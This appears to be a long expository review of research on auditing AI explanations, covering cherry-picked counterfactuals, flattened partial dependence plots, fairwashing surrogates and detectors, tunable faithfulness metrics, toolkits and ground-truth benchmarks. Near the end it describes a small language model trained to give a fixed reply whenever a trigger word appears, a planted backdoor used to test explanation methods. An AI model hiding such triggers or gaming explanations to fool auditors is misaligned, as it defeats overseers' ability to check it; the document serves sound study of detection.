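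### What an auditor with full access can catch

Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the process behind an explanation. With full procedural access, the provider states its models, methods and ranking rule, and shares the code and the random seeds, which are numbers that make a program repeat the same "random" choices on every run. With partial procedural access, the auditor gets only some of this. With explanation-only access, the auditor has only the explanations, as when refused applicants compare their letters. These levels are separate from black-box and white-box access, which describe access to the model itself.

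Even with full access, an auditor can check only what the provider states. To test how much this matters, Hinns and colleagues played both provider and auditor on Adult, a standard dataset of US census records. They ran DiCE with ten different seeds to get ten candidate explanations for each person. As the provider, they secretly avoided any explanation that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status.

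In one version, the provider claimed to choose explanations by distance. The auditor reran the procedure and caught the provider, because the explanations were not always the closest ones. Distance is fine-grained and rarely produces ties, so a hidden preference tends to show.

In another version, the provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changed inputs. Many candidate explanations tie on this coarse measure, and a provider can break ties however it likes. When the auditor checked the first ten people, every explanation was consistent with the stated rule. Among the first 100, eight explanations were worse than an available alternative.

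Part of the trouble is that the sample is small. If eight cases in 100 break the rule, ten randomly chosen cases will miss all of them about 43% of the time, while 36 cases give a 95% chance of finding at least one. An auditor with the code could easily check 36 cases. But a larger sample only tests a rule that the provider has already stated. A provider that sees the sample first can look for a rule that fits, although finding a respectable one presumably gets harder with every added case.

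### When the seeds are missing

Without the seeds, an auditor can't reproduce the exact explanations and has to judge whether they look like honest ones. The obvious approach is to compare quality scores, because a provider that rejects the best explanations to avoid mentioning gender should give worse ones on average.

Hinns and colleagues tested this with 200 runs, each averaged over the same 500 people. Half of the runs could change any input, and the other half could change any except the sensitive ones. In 25 of the 100 pairs matched by seed, the restricted run changed fewer inputs on average than the unrestricted one, so it scored better on the measure that was meant to reveal the restriction.

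This happens because of the way DiCE searches. The version in the experiment swaps in values from other people's records, starting with one input and adding more until the decision changes, and it stops at the first success. It doesn't look for the best explanation, so removing some inputs from the search can help it by steering it away from useless changes. (The next section deals with other ways in which quality scores can flatter an explanation.)

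In the remaining 75 pairs the restricted run did no better, so the restriction probably does affect the scores on average. But a real auditor would have only one set of explanations from one unknown seed, not pairs to compare, and changing the seed often moved the scores by more than the cherry-picking did. Switching between versions of DiCE moved them even more.

Proving that a provider cherry-picked an explanation is also easier than proving that it didn't. An auditor needs only one better-ranked candidate to prove that an explanation was not the top one, but may have to check every candidate to prove that it was. The list of candidates is finite in practice because computers store numbers with limited precision, but it is usually enormous.

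These experiments used one dataset, one type of model and one family of counterfactual programs. They establish that deliberate selection can go undetected within ordinary variation, and they make it seem unlikely that a general-purpose detector based on quality scores would work. No lenders took part, so the experiments don't show how common selection is.

Hinns and colleagues prove that detection fails when an auditor sees only the explanation, but their proof requires the extreme assumption that any model and any method might lie behind it. Every conceivable explanation is then a candidate, and nobody can rule out that one of them ranks higher than the one given. Most auditors would know more than that. They might know, for instance, that the lender claims to use a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs as Alice's lender does.

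That knowledge can occasionally expose a false account. Suppose a model approves applicants of one gender only if they earn more than €50,000, and applicants of the other gender only if they earn €50,000 or less. Some refused applicants would be told in their letters to earn more, and others to earn less. A linear model gives income the same weight for everyone, so it can't produce both kinds of letter. Applicants who compared theirs could conclude that the lender's description of its model was false. Retail banks often use simple linear scorecards, but Hinns and colleagues note that this is largely custom and that no law requires it.

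### A neutral plot from a model that is not neutral

In all of these cases the provider leaves the model alone and chooses among true explanations. In older work, researchers changed the model so that the explanation method itself gave a misleading result. Goethals and colleagues recount the best-known finding, by Slack and colleagues in 2020, that a biased model can keep making biased decisions about people while its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. Both methods feed the model artificial variations of a case, and the model can behave differently on these than on real cases. Other researchers obtained comparable results with neural networks and with images. Almost invisible changes to an image left the model's output the same but drastically altered the explanation.

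Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, extended this work to the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average prediction varies with one input. An insurance journal published a version of the study in 2025. To calculate the plot's value for age 20, a program sets every customer's age to 20, leaves their other details unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. Some of the resulting customers could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 40 years of driving experience, but the model's predictions for them still count towards the average.

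Regulators rely on these plots. In its guidance, the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners expects insurers that set prices with certain complex models to supply plots of how each input relates to the prediction and a rational explanation of the relationship.

The main experiment used 99,918 French motor insurance records and a model that predicted claims from 14 inputs, including the driver's age. Age and years since getting a licence had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 means that they move in perfect step. In Huang's *Why AI interpretations might be lying to you*, the plot for the original model rises with age from 0.140 to 0.160 predicted claims, or about 14%. After the researchers altered the model, the plot was almost flat, at around 0.142. Yet Huang and Hooker write in an article for the Wharton School that predictions for real policyholders were "largely unchanged". Older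 drivers would have kept paying for their age, while a regulator checking the plot would have seen almost no effect of age.

Xin and colleagues showed that this can also work when inputs are far from interchangeable. They created artificial data with six inputs that had a correlation of just 0.3 with one another, too weak to notice on a scatter plot. The altered model kept 92.09% of the original predictions, so the disguise could change the prediction in about 8% of cases. The same model also made an input with no effect appear to have a strong one. This result could matter for rules about the relative importance of inputs. California, for example, requires three mandatory factors to carry more weight in car insurance prices than any optional ones. Xin and colleagues think their approach could be extended to hide a breach of such a rule, though they did not test it on an actual price filing.

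They also obtained flat plots for age and race in a model that predicted reoffending, using fewer than 6,000 records from Florida. That dataset is much smaller than the insurance one, and its inputs are less strongly correlated with age.

A regulator can notice the deception by asking for a separate curve for each person instead of just the average. On the Florida data, these curves looked odd when the chart included all of them, but a chart with just the 10th and 90th percentiles revealed far less. Xin and colleagues suspect that a more careful disguise would be harder to see even on the full chart. Their experiments assume that the regulator can't inspect the code. A regulator who could, or who compared the model's predictions for real customers of different ages, would have a much better chance of noticing the deception.

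A flat plot can also mislead without anyone intending it. If higher age raises the prediction for half of the customers and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, the two effects cancel out in the average. An auditor who finds that a flat plot hides an effect of age therefore cannot conclude from this alone that there was fraud.

This research doesn't show whether any insurer has deliberately flattened a plot, because the researchers built the deceptive models themselves. The closest thing to evidence from the market concerns prices rather than explanations. In *When algorithms set your premium* (July 2026), Huang reported that standard audit methods flagged none of 34 Illinois car insurers for proxy discrimination, in which a neutral-looking input stands in for a protected trait such as race. Corrected methods flagged all 34, and 16 of them exceeded the threshold for substantive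 discrimination. This suggests that a clean result from a standard check is weaker evidence than it sounds, though it doesn't mean that the insurers gave misleading explanations.

### Simplified copies of unfair models

Another common way to explain a complex model is to train a simple one, such as a short list of rules, to imitate it. Researchers call the simple model a surrogate and call its rate of agreement with the original its fidelity. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced that term for the risk that a company uses an explanation to make an unfair model look fair. Its experiments on real datasets showed that high-fidelity surrogates can do this.

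A made-up example shows how that is possible. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. An auditor asks for a surrogate, and the lender could provide either of the two in this table:

| | Lender's model | Honest surrogate | Misleading surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 60 | 58 | 50 |
| Women approved | 40 | 42 | 50 |
| Gap | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Fidelity | | 90% | 90% |
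| Men wrongly shown as refused / approved | | 6 / 4 | 10 / 0 |
| Women wrongly shown as refused / approved | | 4 / 6 | 0 / 10 |

One of the two surrogates completely hides the gap, but both agree with the model on nine people out of ten, so an auditor who checks only fidelity can't tell them apart.

The honest surrogate also hides some of the gap, and *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is unavoidable. Let T be the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and F the share of its refusals that the surrogate wrongly approves. If T and F are the same for both groups, the surrogate understates the gap by the true gap times (1 + F − T). In the example, T is 0.9 and F is 0.1, so the surrogate understates the 20-point gap by 20 × 0.2, or 4 points. The shortfall is zero only if the model is fair or the surrogate copies it perfectly.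 An auditor therefore can't infer that the company cheated just because a surrogate looks fairer than the model.

The bottom two rows of the table are more informative. The honest surrogate gets 10% of the approvals and 10% of the refusals wrong among both men and women. The misleading surrogate's errors all go against men or in favour of women. Shamsabadi and colleagues built a detector, FRAUD-Detect, that looks for this kind of difference between groups. It needs only the two models' decisions, so the company doesn't have to disclose how its own model works.

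The detector separated misleading surrogates from honest ones in tests on three datasets, with four types of complex model and two types of surrogate. In a further test, the pretend companies knew about the detector and tried to evade it. Those that succeeded were left with gaps of more than 10 percentage points between the groups, so they could no longer make the model look fair. This is the most encouraging result in this line of research, but the auditor still has to decide how large a difference is suspicious, because an imperfect surrogate will have some difference by accident.

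A year earlier, in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that a surrogate designed to excuse one set of decisions also excused later ones it had not been designed for, and could even excuse those of a different model. They were more pessimistic about detection, inferring that it would be difficult in practice. Their finding rules out the simple defence of asking the company for a surrogate and trying it on new applicants. It doesn't conflict with the success of FRAUD-Detect, which compares errors between groups.

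How well a detector works also depends on the kind of manipulation the company uses. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) presents a method that looks for inconsistencies left by manipulation. On the Adult dataset, the method detected one kind of manipulation 80% of the time and another only 57%. The kind it detected more often made its changes at random, which spread the inconsistencies across the whole protected group instead of concentrating them in one part. An auditor can't know in advance which kind to expect.

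Outsiders face the same ambiguity when they produce the explanations themselves. Researchers who can't get into a company's system often train their own imitation of it and explain that instead. Rawal and colleagues show that a company can contest the results, because a different imitation gives different explanations. The company can therefore dispute even an accurate finding of discrimination, as easily as an auditor can dispute a misleading denial.

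In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) draw the most sweeping conclusion. They argue that post-hoc explanations are structurally incapable of certifying that a model reasons fairly, and that all of them carry an inherent risk of fairwashing. The claim about certification fits the evidence fairly well, since passing FRAUD-Detect doesn't prove that a company is honest. But it doesn't mean that outsiders can never detect fairwashing, because the detectors did catch many of the misleading surrogates.

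### When applicants pool their explanations

Even if a single applicant can't check an explanation, a consumer group might be able to by collecting the data, decisions and explanations of, say, 10,000 applicants and looking for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much material this would take.

An explanation here is a simple rule plus a region in which the rule is supposed to hold. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that, among people like them, it approves anyone who earns more than €40,000. "People like them" is the region. The explanation is poor if the rule and the model often disagree about people in that region. The auditor first sets a tolerance, say 5% disagreement, and then tries to estimate what share of all explanations exceed it.

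To test the rule, the auditor needs other people who fall within the region, but the share of people who do shrinks very quickly as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a region covers half of the range of each input, and that the inputs are unrelated and evenly spread. With 14 inputs, as in the Australian credit data, the region contains one person in 2¹⁴, or about one in 16,000. The consumer group, with 10,000 members, would have on average fewer than one other person to check the rule against. With 50 inputs, the region contains about one person in a million billion.

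Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that this limit applies to any auditor in that position, whatever analysis they use. They also proved that auditing is feasible when the regions are reasonably large. Since the regions are often tiny in practice, they conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations of complex models, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Even a successful audit of this kind would be only a minimum, because a rule can match the model closely and still mislead in some other way. In the Adult experiment, for example, every counterfactual that the pretend provider sent was true.

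The proof covers LIME and several other methods but not SHAP, whose explanations have no clear region. It also assumes that the auditor works with randomly drawn people. An auditor who can choose the inputs could presumably invent applicants inside the region and test the model on them. This is a good reason to insist on at least black-box access.

*XAudit* (2022) reaches a much more hopeful conclusion about this kind of auditor, finding that counterfactual explanations are extremely helpful when the model is linear. The auditor wants to know whether a company's model is sensitive to a particular input, such as gender. It sends the company cases of its own choosing, and the company keeps the model secret but returns a decision and an explanation for each one.

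This is probably because, in a linear model whose inputs can take any value, the shortest route from refusal to approval, measured in ordinary straight-line distance, changes every input in proportion to its weight. A single exact counterfactual therefore reveals the relative importance of all the inputs, including gender. But this works only if the company returns the nearest counterfactual. Alice's lender chose the raise and two more years of work from a list of true alternatives, so the auditor would have learned nothing from it about the 20 points for being a man.

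## How explanation quality is scored and why the scores can be tuned

An auditor who can't find out how a lender picked an explanation could try to score the explanation itself. There are plenty of formulas for this. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use automatic quality metrics and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Seth and Sankarapu use a simpler scheme of six families:

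| Family | What earns a good score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The output changes as the explanation implies when someone changes the inputs | If the explanation ranks income first, changing income moves the loan score most |
| Robustness | Nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations | A €1 raise doesn't reorder Alice's reasons |
| Localisation | The explanation points to the part of the input that people marked as relevant | A heatmap, which colours an image by importance, covers the tumour in a scan |
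| Complexity | The explanation is simple enough to take in | It lists three reasons instead of 40 |
| Randomisation | The explanation changes when someone scrambles the model's weights | A heatmap that stays the same can't be describing that model |
| Axiomatic | The method obeys formal rules | The contributions add up to the difference they are meant to explain |

Some of these criteria are easy to satisfy. If a lender sent every refused applicant the same one-line reason, its explanations would be perfectly robust and very simple. Both columns of Alice's table, including the one that gives gender no weight, would pass the axiomatic check because they add up. Localisation is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If a model recognises a disease from a hospital's stamp in the corner of the scan, a faithful heatmap highlights the stamp and gets a bad localisation score.

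Faithfulness matters most to an auditor, but faithfulness metrics also leave the tester the most settings to choose. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, count at least three in faithfulness metrics, while localisation metrics usually have one or none.

### Removing inputs in order of importance

The usual faithfulness test deletes the input step by step. For an image, the tester ranks the pixels by the importance the explanation gives them and divides them into equal groups. The tester replaces the top group with something uninformative, such as random noise, and records the model's confidence in its original answer. The tester then replaces the next group as well, recording the confidence each time, until the whole image has been replaced. The score is the area under the curve of these confidences. If the explanation ranks the pixels that matter most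 to the model first, confidence drops early and the area is small, so a lower score is better.

A model with inputs a, b and c outputs 3a + 2b + c, so its output is 6 when all three inputs are 1. One explanation ranks the inputs in the order a, b, c, which matches the weights, and a rival explanation ranks them in reverse. To score an explanation, the tester replaces the inputs one at a time in the ranked order. The replacement values could be 0 for all three, or 1 for a and 0 for the others. The tester then averages each pair of neighbouring outputs and adds up the averages to get the area under the curve. With 0 for all three, the order a, b, c gives outputs of 6, 3, 1 and 0, so the area is 4.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 7.

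| Replacement values (a, b, c) | Order of removal | Outputs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | a, b, c | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 7 |
| 0, 0, 0 | c, b, a | 6, 5, 3, 0 | 11 |
| 1, 0, 0 | a, b, c | 6, 6, 4, 3 | 14.5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | c, b, a | 6, 5, 3, 3 | 12.5 |

When inputs are replaced with zeros, the explanation that matches the weights wins, scoring 7 against 11 (lower is better). With the other replacement values, it loses, scoring 14.5 against 12.5. Input a has the largest weight, but it was already 1, so replacing it with 1 changes nothing and makes it look irrelevant.

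The same thing can happen with real data. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that setting pixels to zero, which turns them black, can work for photographs but is a poor choice for images with a black background, where it may not change the output. Similarly, if Alice's lender replaced her details with those of the average woman, her gender would stay the same. Replacing it would not change her score, so an explanation that ranked gender last would do well. The lender could use the same comparison group to produce the explanation and to test it, so the test would repeat the questionable choice and the explanation would pass.

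Another weakness is that the test uses inputs unlike any in the model's training data. When most of an image is noise, the model's confidence may fall because the image is unfamiliar, not because the important parts are gone. A provider could presumably also train a model to behave differently on half-erased inputs, much like the biased models that LIME and SHAP failed to detect.

### How far a tester can move the ranking

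Wickstrøm and colleagues wanted to know how much a tester could gain by choosing among settings that researchers already use. They tried 18 combinations of three settings: the size of the pixel groups (three options), what replaced the pixels (two kinds of random noise, or blurring), and whether the importance numbers were rescaled.

One study compared three explanation methods on four sets of images. Saliency measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel, LRP traces the output back through the network layer by layer, and KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP. On handwritten digits, changing only how pixels were replaced changed which method scored best. With uniform noise, Saliency scored best at 20.23 (lower is better), followed by KernelSHAP at 23.94 and LRP at 25.19. With blurring, LRP scored best at 19.31, followed by Saliency at 22.96 and KernelSHAP at 24.87.

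They then searched for the settings that gave each method its lowest, and so best, score. When every method could have its own settings, the scores fell, for example from 25.20 to 7.86 for LRP on the digits. Part of this drop is probably arithmetic. A digit has 784 pixels, so groups of 28 produce a curve with 28 steps and groups of 56 produce one with 14, and the size of the scores suggests that the researchers didn't divide the area by the number of steps. Still, a company could quote the lower figure and impress a reader who didn't know the group size.

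A stricter search applied the same settings to all three methods and looked for settings that put a chosen method first. On chest X-rays, it found them for each method. On the digits, it could put LRP or Saliency first, but not KernelSHAP. On pictures of clothing and on everyday photographs, Saliency stayed ahead whichever method the search tried to put first, although its lead on the photographs shrank from about 3% to under 1%. So a tester can't always get the result they want, but an outsider who sees one set of scores can't tell whether other reasonable settings would have reversed the ranking.

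As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks the methods under every acceptable combination of settings and averages the ranks. Lower is better, and across all four datasets LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41. Saliency had come first on three of the four datasets under the original settings, so averaging reversed the conclusion most readers would have drawn. The gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is tiny compared with the variation in their ranks, so neither is clearly better.

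Averaging takes a lot of computation, and somebody still has to decide which settings are acceptable. A provider that can't choose a single setting might instead choose which settings to average over, and Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a badly chosen list could make manipulation easier. The ranks are also relative, so an auditor can see which of three methods did best but not whether any is good enough to rely on.

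### Measures that contradict one another

Fixing every setting would not be enough, because there are many faithfulness formulas and they test different claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model that has four inputs and an output of 20. Removing a single input lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which one it is. They give three explanations of that output and score each by three published measures:

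- Infidelity is the average squared error when the explanation's numbers predict how the output will change.
- Sufficiency is the output lost when the tester keeps only the two top-ranked inputs.
- Comprehensiveness is the output lost when the tester removes those two.

| Explanation (importance of inputs 1 to 4) | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
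|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation comes first on one measure, so a provider could cite a respectable metric in support of whichever it preferred.

These contradictions come from the way the model combines its inputs. If it added up weighted inputs, as Alice's lender does, scoring explanations by keeping the top two inputs or by removing them would always produce the same ranking. Here an input can have a large effect alongside other inputs but almost none without them. Removing input 1 lowers the output by 12 points, yet inputs 1 and 2 on their own produce an output of only 1.

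Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight measures and find that each comes down to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They don't conclude that two of the measures must be wrong. A list of reasons can mean that the decision depended on those reasons or that they were enough to produce it, and nobody can test the list before settling which it means. Their argument covers feature attributions and selected inputs, not counterfactuals or self-explanations.

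It is less clear how often the measures disagree on real models. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues, found that several popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly with one another. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the method one metric ranks highest is often ranked lowest by another. The paper advises against treating any single metric as authoritative and recommends that researchers report the disagreements.

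*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement. It applied 17 metrics to 13 explanation methods, using four models that process documents as a combination of text, layout and images. Several faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly, but Monotonicity and a version of the infidelity measure in the table above gave unreliable results.

Agreement between metrics is weaker evidence when they all remove inputs in much the same way, because they can share a mistake. Occlusion, the method that did best overall, covers up parts of the input and records how the output changes. Many of the tests do something similar, which may explain some of its lead.

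Saifullah and colleagues chose their replacement values with unusual care. They tried every combination of candidate replacements for text, layout and image, randomly replaced between 10% and 80% of each document, and measured how well the model still performed. They wanted replacements that remove information without making the document unlike anything the model had seen. Because this test doesn't involve any explanation, an auditor who can run the model could use it to settle the replacement values before seeing what the provider wants to prove.

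*Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) suggests a less demanding safeguard, judging an explanation against its inverse. In the example with three inputs, a score of 14.5 means nothing by itself, but a score of 12.5 for the reverse order would show that something was wrong with either the explanation or the test.

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes that each metric come with a form giving evidence that it works, its relationship to other metrics, and its "gaming risk". Under "gaming risk", the metric's developers would describe how a method could score highly without getting any better at what the metric is supposed to measure. This would help an auditor know where to look, but it depends on developers being candid about their own metrics' weaknesses.

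### What Quantus, OpenXAI and M4 settle

Shared software could remove some of the tester's freedom. Quantus, an open-source toolkit, is the broadest of the three discussed here, with metrics from all six families. It supplies the formulas and default settings but leaves the user to choose the metrics, the data and any changes to the defaults. For instance, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) selects two of Quantus's faithfulness metrics as well suited to its data. Another team could just as reasonably have picked two others.

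According to *Open and Extensible Benchmark for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2025), OpenXAI includes datasets, models, 22 metrics and a public leaderboard, and has numbered versions so that users can track changes to the evaluation. However, *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (Le, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) reports that the leaderboard scores come from the developers themselves.

Many of OpenXAI's metrics also require the correct explanation to be known in advance. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) used eight of these metrics, but only two, PGI and PGU, worked for neural networks. PGI disturbs the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and gives a better score if the output changes a lot, while PGU disturbs the remaining inputs and gives a better score if the output changes little. The study casts doubt on both, partly because the tester has to decide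 how strongly to disturb the inputs. The choice of settings therefore remains a problem for neural networks, the models that most need explaining.

M4 fixes two tasks, recognising objects in photographs and judging whether film reviews are positive, and averages five faithfulness metrics into a single score. Users therefore don't have to choose one metric, but the average hides any disagreement among the five. Seth and Sankarapu add that M4 ignores robustness.

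Le and colleagues tested whether different programs give comparable numbers for a metric of the same name. They explained a model's answer for one handwritten digit by three methods, then computed the infidelity of each explanation with the original code and three toolkits, all at their default settings. For the same explanation, the original code gave 1.21, InterpretDL (the package that contains M4) gave 2.36, Captum gave 5,735 and Quantus gave 24,780. Le and colleagues attribute the differences to the programs' default ways of disturbing the image. All four programs ranked the three methods in the same order, although one image is not much evidence. A regulator could therefore compare scores from one program with some confidence, but a pass mark of, say, 100 would be meaningless unless the regulator also specified the program and its settings.

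The toolkits also leave out many of the kinds of explanation that the law is likely to produce. Le and colleagues surveyed 17 toolkits in late 2022 and counted 86 metrics, most of them for feature attributions or heatmaps. None of the toolkits covered explanations in words or counterfactual explanations, the form that the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. They also had no metric for whether an explanation is relevant to its user's needs.

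### What researchers test in practice

Regulators can find little established practice to copy in the research literature. In *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed papers on recommendation systems. It found that researchers strongly favoured testing whether a system is built to its designers' specifications over testing whether it works as intended in the real world.

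Werner (2025) reports in *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards* that 88% of the papers used case studies and 63% compared the system with others. Only 19% used surveys, and 4% evaluated the system in operation. CSET cautions that other fields may differ. It studied published research partly because developers don't always disclose how they evaluate their systems, so practice inside companies could be better or worse.

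Few papers on explainable AI seem to test their explanations on people, though estimates vary widely. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in their titles or abstracts. The team reviewed those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their explanations on people.

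The true share is almost certainly higher. The published search terms include "experiment", "trial" and "interview" but not "study", so the search would miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that even a tenfold error would leave the figure at 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated with users and one in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone. The earlier review is probably a better guide to papers that propose new methods, but it also found that most were not tested on people.

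Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

### The price of fixing the settings

A standard that relied on a faithfulness score would have to fix at least the following:

| Setting | Risk if the provider chooses | Cost of fixing it |
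|---|---|---|
| Metric | The provider can use the one on which its explanation wins | The metric may test a different claim from the one that matters in a particular use |
| Replacement values | Rankings can reverse | No value suits all data; black is unsuitable where the background is already black |
| Size of the groups | Scores change, and rankings can too | Small groups need more computation and can provoke odd reactions from the model; large ones blur differences |
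| How much to remove | Near-empty inputs can distort the result | An early stop leaves the lower-ranked inputs untested |
| Rescaling and summary formula | Methods gain or lose for reasons unrelated to faithfulness | Different explanation methods produce numbers on very different scales |
| Software and version | The same metric can give 1.21 or 24,780 | The standard covers only the data and explanations that the software supports |

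Many of these settings depend on the data, so Wickstrøm and colleagues conclude that scores from different datasets aren't comparable. A single pass mark for X-rays, loans and insurance would therefore make no sense. A regulator would need separate settings for each use, and would have to revise them as the data changed.

Developers can tune their explanations to a fixed test. Seth and Sankarapu warn that explanations optimised for a particular metric can score well without reflecting the model's real decision process. A regulator could keep some test cases secret, but that wouldn't help much if the scoring formula itself rewarded the wrong thing.

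The purpose of an explanation can settle some of these choices but not all of them, as loan refusals in the United States show. A lender that refuses credit there must state its "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the rule, these must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The interpretation allows more than one way of picking them. It suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. As in Alice's case, the lender can choose the comparison group.

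Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing notices that tell applicants why they were turned down, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among groups of related inputs, and reports the groups with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues, who examined which of the procedure's settings the law and its aims can justify, argue that the reference profile should score close to the minimum for approval, because applicants need to learn where they fell short. The procedure allows this, but the bank's researchers illustrated it with a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile on every input when values are ranked from least to most favourable. A regulator could easily specify which reference profile to use.

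The treatment of inputs that act together is much harder to fix. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points evenly, giving 2 to each input, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the reasons in the notice. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

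Ranking each input by what it would change on its own solves this case but fails in another. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two inputs is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither input, and the notice may mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues do not choose between the rules. A regulator could impose either one, and outsiders could check whether lenders followed it, but under both rules some applicants would get notices that left out what they most needed to know.

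## Benchmarks built on models whose true behaviour is known

The formulas in the previous section are all substitutes for knowing the correct explanation. When researchers train a known rule or habit into a model, they can check directly whether an explanation method finds it. Outsiders can repeat the check without taking anyone's word for the result, as long as the model actually follows the rule it was trained to follow.

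### The rule in the data and the rule in the model

That condition is easy to miss because researchers often plant the rule only in the training data. *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa, 2025) presents 11 artificial datasets, each with 10,000 cases and 48 inputs. Each case has a list of the inputs that produced its outcome. An attribution earns points for finding those inputs, ranking them correctly, and leaving out the others.

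However, the model may have learned a different rule from the one that generated the data. Suppose researchers invent 10,000 loan applicants whose repayment depends only on income, and the women earn less. A model could learn to give women lower scores, using gender as a rough substitute for income. A faithful attribution would then include gender, which would be a mistake according to the answer key.

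*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes what produced the outcomes in the data from what drives the model's output. An auditor needs to know what drives the output, but Moustafa's key records what produced the outcomes. The two presumably differ most on the hardest of the 11 datasets, where a trained model predicts worst, and those datasets count most in Moustafa's overall score.

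*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets the weights of small neural networks by hand instead of training them, so that each network computes a chosen formula exactly. Each network isolates one kind of reasoning. All seven attribution methods tested were almost perfect on a network that computes a weighted sum. They did worse on a network in which one input could cancel another, as when a normal temperature lowers a patient's predicted risk of death unless the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. On that network, KernelSHAP had an average squared error of 0.470, while another program that also estimates Shapley values had 0.055.

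The same tests exposed a fault in Captum, one of the toolkits that gave such different infidelity scores for one handwritten digit. Its version of the attribution method DeepLIFT applies a correction at the wrong point in the calculation. On a network where some inputs have no effect on the answer, this produced an error of 62.9, which fell to zero once Lee and colleagues applied the correction where DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended. A regulator that required a particular program could use tests like these to check that it works as documented.

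Miró-Nicolau and colleagues train a model and find the correct explanations by experiment, changing one part of an input and recording how much the output changes. In their images of artificial bird silhouettes, for example, they might remove the wings. The training data in this line of work includes birds with missing parts, so removing the wings doesn't create an unfamiliar kind of input, which was a weakness of the deletion tests. The approach also works for inaccurate models, because the causes of a model's wrong answers are as well defined as the causes of its right ones. Their time-series classifier scored only 0.63 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. They tested nine explanation methods in all and report significant limitations.

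Both approaches still require a decision about what an attribution is supposed to mean. Lee and colleagues mostly work out the right answer by setting inputs to zero, so their answer key depends on the replacement value, just as the deletion tests did. If the lender's software stored a woman as 0, the key would give Alice's gender no weight. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower each input in a table by one small step, which measures something different. A method can lose points on either benchmark because it uses another reasonable definition of attribution.

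Lee and colleagues planted a simpler behaviour in a small language model. They trained it to give a fixed reply whenever a certain word appears in the prompt, so a correct explanation should point to that word. In one version of the model, the best of five methods put all the importance on the trigger word. In another version, which responded to the word less reliably, the same method scored 0.078 out of 1. The five methods ranked in the same order on both versions, but the best method's score changed so much that a fixed pass mark would have meant little.

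### True, false and missing self-explanations

An auditor can also ask a language model what rule it follows. If the model describes it, a team using a tool to read the model's internal activity will probably find the rule too, and may credit the tool for the finding. *Pando*, published in April 2026, calls this the elicitation confounder and addresses it by controlling both the rule each model follows and what the model says about that rule.

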